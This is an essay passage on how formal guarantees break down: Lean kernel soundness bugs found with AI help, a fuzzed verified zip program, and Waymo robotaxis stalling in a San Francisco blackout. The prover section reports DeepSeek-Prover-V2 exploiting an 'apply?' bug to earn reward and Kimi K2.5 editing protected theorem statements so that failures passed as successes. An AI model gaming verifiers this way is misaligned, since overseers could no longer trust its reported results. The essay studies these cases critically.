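Even when nobody is looking for loopholes, a prover is more likely to solve problems that have an easy misreading. Suppose that 7% of the 700 problems have a reading that makes them easy. A prover that solves all of these but only 2% of the rest will produce 49 empty answers and 13 meaningful ones, so 79% of its correct answers will be empty, the same share as in the study. If the prover could solve half of the remaining problems, the share would fall to 13%. Empty answers make up the largest share of correct answers when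 the problems are much too hard for the prover, so an unexpected success on such problems deserves the most suspicion.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even when a formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim, a bug in the kernel can cause it to accept a false theorem. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

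skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from the Lean developers' later account of the incident. The bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel makes an auxiliary version of the outer type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its contents used, this version omitted it and the kernel never checked it. Someone could therefore put an invalid expression in that parameter and use it to prove "False", a statement from which every other statement follows.

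Lean's usual interface would have rejected the invalid expression. Kumar's proof avoided this by using *metaprogramming*, in which a program constructs a definition and sends it directly to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

Nanoda did check the parameter that Lean's kernel missed, but older versions had an unrelated bug in how they checked *projections*, expressions that take one part out of a larger object. Because the kernel ignored the parameter, the proof could contain anything there, including an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so people using the current version were protected.

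A second checker protects well against accidental errors. If a random bad proof gets past each of two checkers with probability one in a million, and their bugs are unrelated, it gets past both with probability one in a trillion. But someone who knows a bug in each can sometimes build one proof that exploits both, as Kumar did. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

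Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two bugs became known so close together, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests instead that models had recently become strong enough to find the kernel bug. This has some support, since Patrick Hulin had already found a different kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit Hulin's bug, and it did not affect *comparator*, the tool the developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, Kumar's bug did affect *comparator*.

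Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expected more cases. In a comment quoted by Openwall (2026), a security project, he wrote that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three further ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models:

- The kernel stored earlier answers about which expressions were equal and combined them incorrectly. Its next answer could therefore depend on the order of the questions. Nanoda rejected both proofs that exploited this.
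- In some cases, the kernel failed to reject an invalid expression when it tested whether something was a proposition. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
- A counter in Lean's supporting software could overflow and corrupt the computer's memory, provided that the machine had at least 18 gigabytes free. Nanoda was not affected, because it doesn't use that software.

The developers fixed all three in the version described in Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, exploiting any of them takes deliberately constructed input. They are therefore a concern mainly for people checking a stranger's proof, rather than for mathematicians checking their own.

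Machine Logic's blog post about Kumar's disproof, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

### A verified compression program

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, and proved in Lean that it works. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives one of the main theorems. In ordinary notation, it is

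decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, if data has fewer than 1024³ bytes.

So anyone who compresses a file smaller than about 1.07 billion bytes, at any compression level, gets the same file back after decompressing it. The theorem states this limit explicitly, and a program can check it by measuring the file. A June version of the theorem, in a presentation from Lean (2026), lets the user choose the limit and guarantees the result for data no larger than that.

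Neither version covers compressed files made by anything other than lean-zip's own compressor. An attacker would send such a file, with contents that the compressor might never produce. The blogger tested this case with *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. A Claude agent ran the tests, and the blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't be discouraged by knowing the code had been verified.

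The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults outside it. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. This code used the size stated in a file's header without checking it. The header of a 156-byte file could give a size of several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

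The other was in the *Lean runtime*, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. As with the verified neural networks that failed in rounded arithmetic, the fault arose because machine arithmetic differs from ideal arithmetic.

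The fuzzers searched for crashes, so their failure to break the verified code is stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary runs would be. It doesn't prove that the code has no memory errors, and it is partly due to Lean's type system, which prevents many of these errors in any Lean program. The blogger concludes that "Verification works where it is applied", and cites a similar result from 2011, when researchers testing CompCert, a verified compiler, found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization steps.

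### Deliberate searches and accidental discoveries

AI provers could lead to more exceptions in two ways. People can use them to look for faults, or the provers can run into faults while they look for proofs. Most of the evidence from 2026 is of deliberate searching:

| Exception | How it came to light | Was someone looking for faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz statement that included zero | A Lean user read the statement | No, the omission was an accident |
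| Empty answers to Erdős problems | Experts reviewed Aletheia's answers | No, Aletheia was looking for solutions |
| Bug behind the Collatz "disproof" | Kumar built a proof that passed two checkers | Yes |
| Three bugs reported in August | OpenAI used its models for adversarial testing | Yes |
| Two faults outside lean-zip's proofs | A Claude agent ran fuzzers | Yes |

Hulin's discovery was probably deliberate as well. Another was only partly deliberate. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked. The security company had found the underlying bug, in a function that cuts up text, while trying out an AI code-review tool. The company was looking for faults in general, not for a way to prove Fermat's theorem.

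People with AI tools can find these exceptions by searching for them deliberately, but AI systems can also reach them while optimizing for something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one such case. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned by trial and error, with rewards for proofs that Lean accepted. At least three of its published solutions relied on a bug in a Lean command called "apply?", which could report success without a proof that had passed the kernel. In another case, the AI prover Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the statement until Aristotle found the easy proof.

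Some agents changed the statement they were supposed to prove. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, the model Kimi K2.5 often edited protected parts of its file, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem, which then covered only the cases where that hypothesis held. Some of the edits turned failures into apparent successes. Sosso and colleagues then added a check that restored the original text.

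Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". This claim is much broader than the evidence of three faulty solutions and a few similar cases. As recently as December 2025, Rute (2025) described AI systems exploiting Lean's quirks as "rare so far". Agents can also report a flaw instead of exploiting it. In the CLEVER audit, they were allowed to answer that a task was impossible, and Claude correctly reported that the reference specification was at fault in 44 cases while trying to verify its programs. Whether agents report flaws or exploit them may therefore depend heavily on whether an honest report counts as a failure.

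Defenders of formal proof would be largely right to say that, for lean-zip and the kernel, the proofs held wherever they applied and developers repaired the faults quickly. The verified code withstood fuzzing, and the kernel fix took an hour. But a quick fix doesn't show how long attackers could have exploited a bug before it was reported. The runtime bug that the fuzzers found affected every version of Lean up to that time.

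People can save proofs and check them again, which is an unusual advantage. After developers fix a bug in the kernel, anyone can run old proofs through the new version to find out which ones depended on the bug. Rechecking won't catch a misstated theorem, because its proof is valid. Someone has to read the statement and try unusual inputs, such as zero or an empty list.

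## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

A driverless taxi has to decide at once what to do at an intersection where the traffic lights have failed. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat such an intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software has low confidence that the car can go, it sends a confirmation request to a remote employee, and the car waits for the reply.

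This is a design rule rather than a theorem, but like the guarantees in earlier sections, it has an exception clause, which is that a car should stop and ask for help when in doubt. The clause works only if somebody answers quickly. That depends on how many other cars are asking, and on 20 December 2025, hundreds of cars were driving through the same blackout.

### More than 7,000 dark signals

The blackout began with a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company. It started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Nearly a third of the city was dark. Waymo's first detailed account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

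The main trouble started at about 5 pm. Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that requests for confirmation then rose far above their usual number, so remote staff took longer to answer and some cars stood waiting at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The surge came around sunset, which may have contributed, although Waymo doesn't mention the sunset in its filing.

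Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The company had first withheld these figures as a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. (Its summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.)

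*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking the way, so there was some trouble even in the early hours, though Waymo's filing might suggest otherwise. The agency concedes that its records can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

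Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars already out still had to park or return to a depot through streets with no working signals. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo also didn't immediately cancel trips in progress, because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations.

### The conditions a car is designed for

Engineers list in advance the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as permitted roads, speeds and weather. They call these conditions the system's *operational design domain*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, publishes a description of each company's domain.

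The state can also limit the domain itself. The rules it adopted in 2026 allow driverless heavy trucks on local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as distribution centres and fuelling stations. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) justifies this restriction by citing the complexity of areas such as residential neighbourhoods and school zones.

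Such a list resembles a non-degeneracy condition, since both specify where the exceptions are. Anyone can take their time checking whether two lines are parallel. If they are, the theorem about their meeting point doesn't apply, and no further action is needed. But a car must detect an exception with its sensors while it is moving, and it can't simply stop in the middle of a road because the list no longer covers its situation. It needs a *fallback*, a safe response for conditions it can't handle.

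The usual goal of a fallback is a *minimal risk condition*, such as being parked at the side of the road. The term comes from J3016, an engineering standard that sorts driving systems into levels of automation. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. California's 2026 rules use the 2021 edition's definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants.

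In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith identifies the fallback itself as the problem. He argues that a car belongs in level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in level 3. For four years he has been pushing for the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

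A fallback that is acceptable for one car may not be acceptable for a hundred. Drivers can usually get around a single stopped car, but several stopped at one intersection can block it, forcing the cars behind them to stop too.

Waymo designed its cars to handle dark traffic signals. In the blackout, unusually many cars met them at once, but a car can't detect this from its own surroundings because a dark signal looks the same whether one set of lights has failed or a third of the city has lost power. Waymo could have noticed the difference by counting requests from the whole fleet.

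### One operator or fifty

Nobody outside the company knows how often its cars ask for help, so outsiders can't calculate how many remote staff the blackout required. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this figure in February 2026, but none of them gave one, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The numbers in the following example are invented.

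Suppose a company has 500 cars and each request takes an operator one minute:

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Each car asks for help | Once in 10 hours | Every 10 minutes |
| Requests per hour | 50 | 3,000 |
| Operators needed to keep up | Fewer than 1 | 50 |

A cautious company might employ ten operators, enough to handle 12 times the average workload on an ordinary day. If the cars' requests for help are independent, more than ten will arrive in the same minute less than once in a thousand years. Employing ten operators would therefore look like a waste of money to anyone who considered only ordinary days.

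If each car in the blackout needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving, 500 moving cars send 50 requests a minute, but those ten operators can answer only ten. The queue grows until 400 cars are standing still and the 100 still moving send only ten requests a minute. Each car then waits about 40 minutes for an answer, drives for ten minutes and has to wait again.

The calculation leaves out congestion, which would make things worse. It also assumes that operators handle requests in a sensible order, since answering a blocked robotaxi before the one blocking it achieves nothing.

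Waymo's real fallback was larger than the one in the example. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If only San Francisco has a blackout, assistants who normally handle Phoenix or Los Angeles can help there. If each request took a minute and all 70 assistants worked only for the 829 cars, they could answer each car about once every 12 minutes, but the rest of the fleet would get no help.

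This kind of failure becomes easier to overlook as a fleet grows. When requests are independent, random peaks shrink relative to the average in a larger fleet, so a company can employ fewer assistants per car and still answer just as quickly. But in a blackout, requests rise in proportion to the number of cars affected, and there are fewer assistants per car to answer them. Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages, but that it was now changing them to suit its current scale.

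An average failure rate doesn't show this danger either, because it is the same whether stops are spread over a year or all happen on one evening. At the March 2026 city hearing on the blackout, a Waymo representative said that its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. That may well be true, but it doesn't measure how many cars can get stuck at once.

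### A fallback that failed with the cars

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts at first suspected the cars had lost contact with the remote centres when mobile networks failed. Smith considered this too, but also thought that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once there were too many. Waymo's later account supports the view that requests exceeded capacity. But the company hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from too few staff rather than poor management of the queue.

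More broadly, Smith argues that the industry may be treating each car as independent when it is part of a larger system. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and clearing such a jam can require moving the cars in a particular order. A program that considers only one car's surroundings cannot work out that order.

The blackout also weakened the people and facilities meant to deal with stalled cars. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. Some of its own facilities had lost power, so it had begun calling cars back at about 3 pm. Calls to the fire department over 24 hours were 58% above the daily average, which left firefighters less time to move cars. Each fallback might have been adequate on an ordinary day, but the blackout affected them all. As with proof checkers that share a bug,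 multiplying their separate failure probabilities would have greatly underestimated the chance that all of them would be in trouble at once.

Waymo described the blackout as a "novel challenge" for its fleet, but Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former federal safety adviser, told Axios that "this is not an edge case" because California often loses power. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, called the failure entirely foreseeable. He attributes it to operational management, since too many cars needed help at the same time, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

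The critics have the better argument. Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author had recommended that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. Smith and Wansley had also called for planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants. No one can predict exactly when a substation will catch fire, but it is possible to test beforehand what happens to the queue if every car in a district sends a request for help.

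### Changing the exception clause

Waymo has made two changes to address this failure. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. At the hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

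This reduces the number of exceptions instead of adding staff to handle them. In the invented example, removing nine requests in ten would cut the operators needed from 50 to five. But the company had introduced the requests to stop cars from entering an intersection when they shouldn't. The update removes that check during a blackout, when other drivers may behave erratically. The update's benefit also depends on staff marking the region before the queue builds up.

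The city wanted more than a software update and asked the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as fleets grow, along with exercises to test the plans. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the rulemaking needed to address.

New state rules followed in April. They require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The deadline applies only to sending the instruction, and a car stuck in a jam may be unable to follow it. The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, as well as the locations, speeds and weather its cars can drive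 in. Unlike most conditions in an operational design domain, a limit on fleet size applies to all the cars together.

### Fireworks, roadworks and floods

On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge trapped dozens of Waymo cars, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed. The traffic lights were not the problem this time, so an update for dark signals couldn't have helped. As in the blackout, the cars had a common cause of failure, but this one was a scheduled event. The mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. Later that month, a congressman proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews,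 according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

Robotaxis can also fail to detect an exception while driving, as they did with roadworks. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem apparently continued, and in November the DMV ordered the company off California's freeways after further encounters with construction zones (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). This in effect removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain.

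The day after that report, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Several robotaxis got stuck and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

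None of these incidents tested the blackout update, so it is still unclear whether it would prevent another backlog. The July jam shows that the company had not solved the general problem of cars failing together. The company responded better in November, when it acted on the whole fleet before most of the cars could get into trouble, but it had a weather forecast to act on and would have no such warning of a substation fire.
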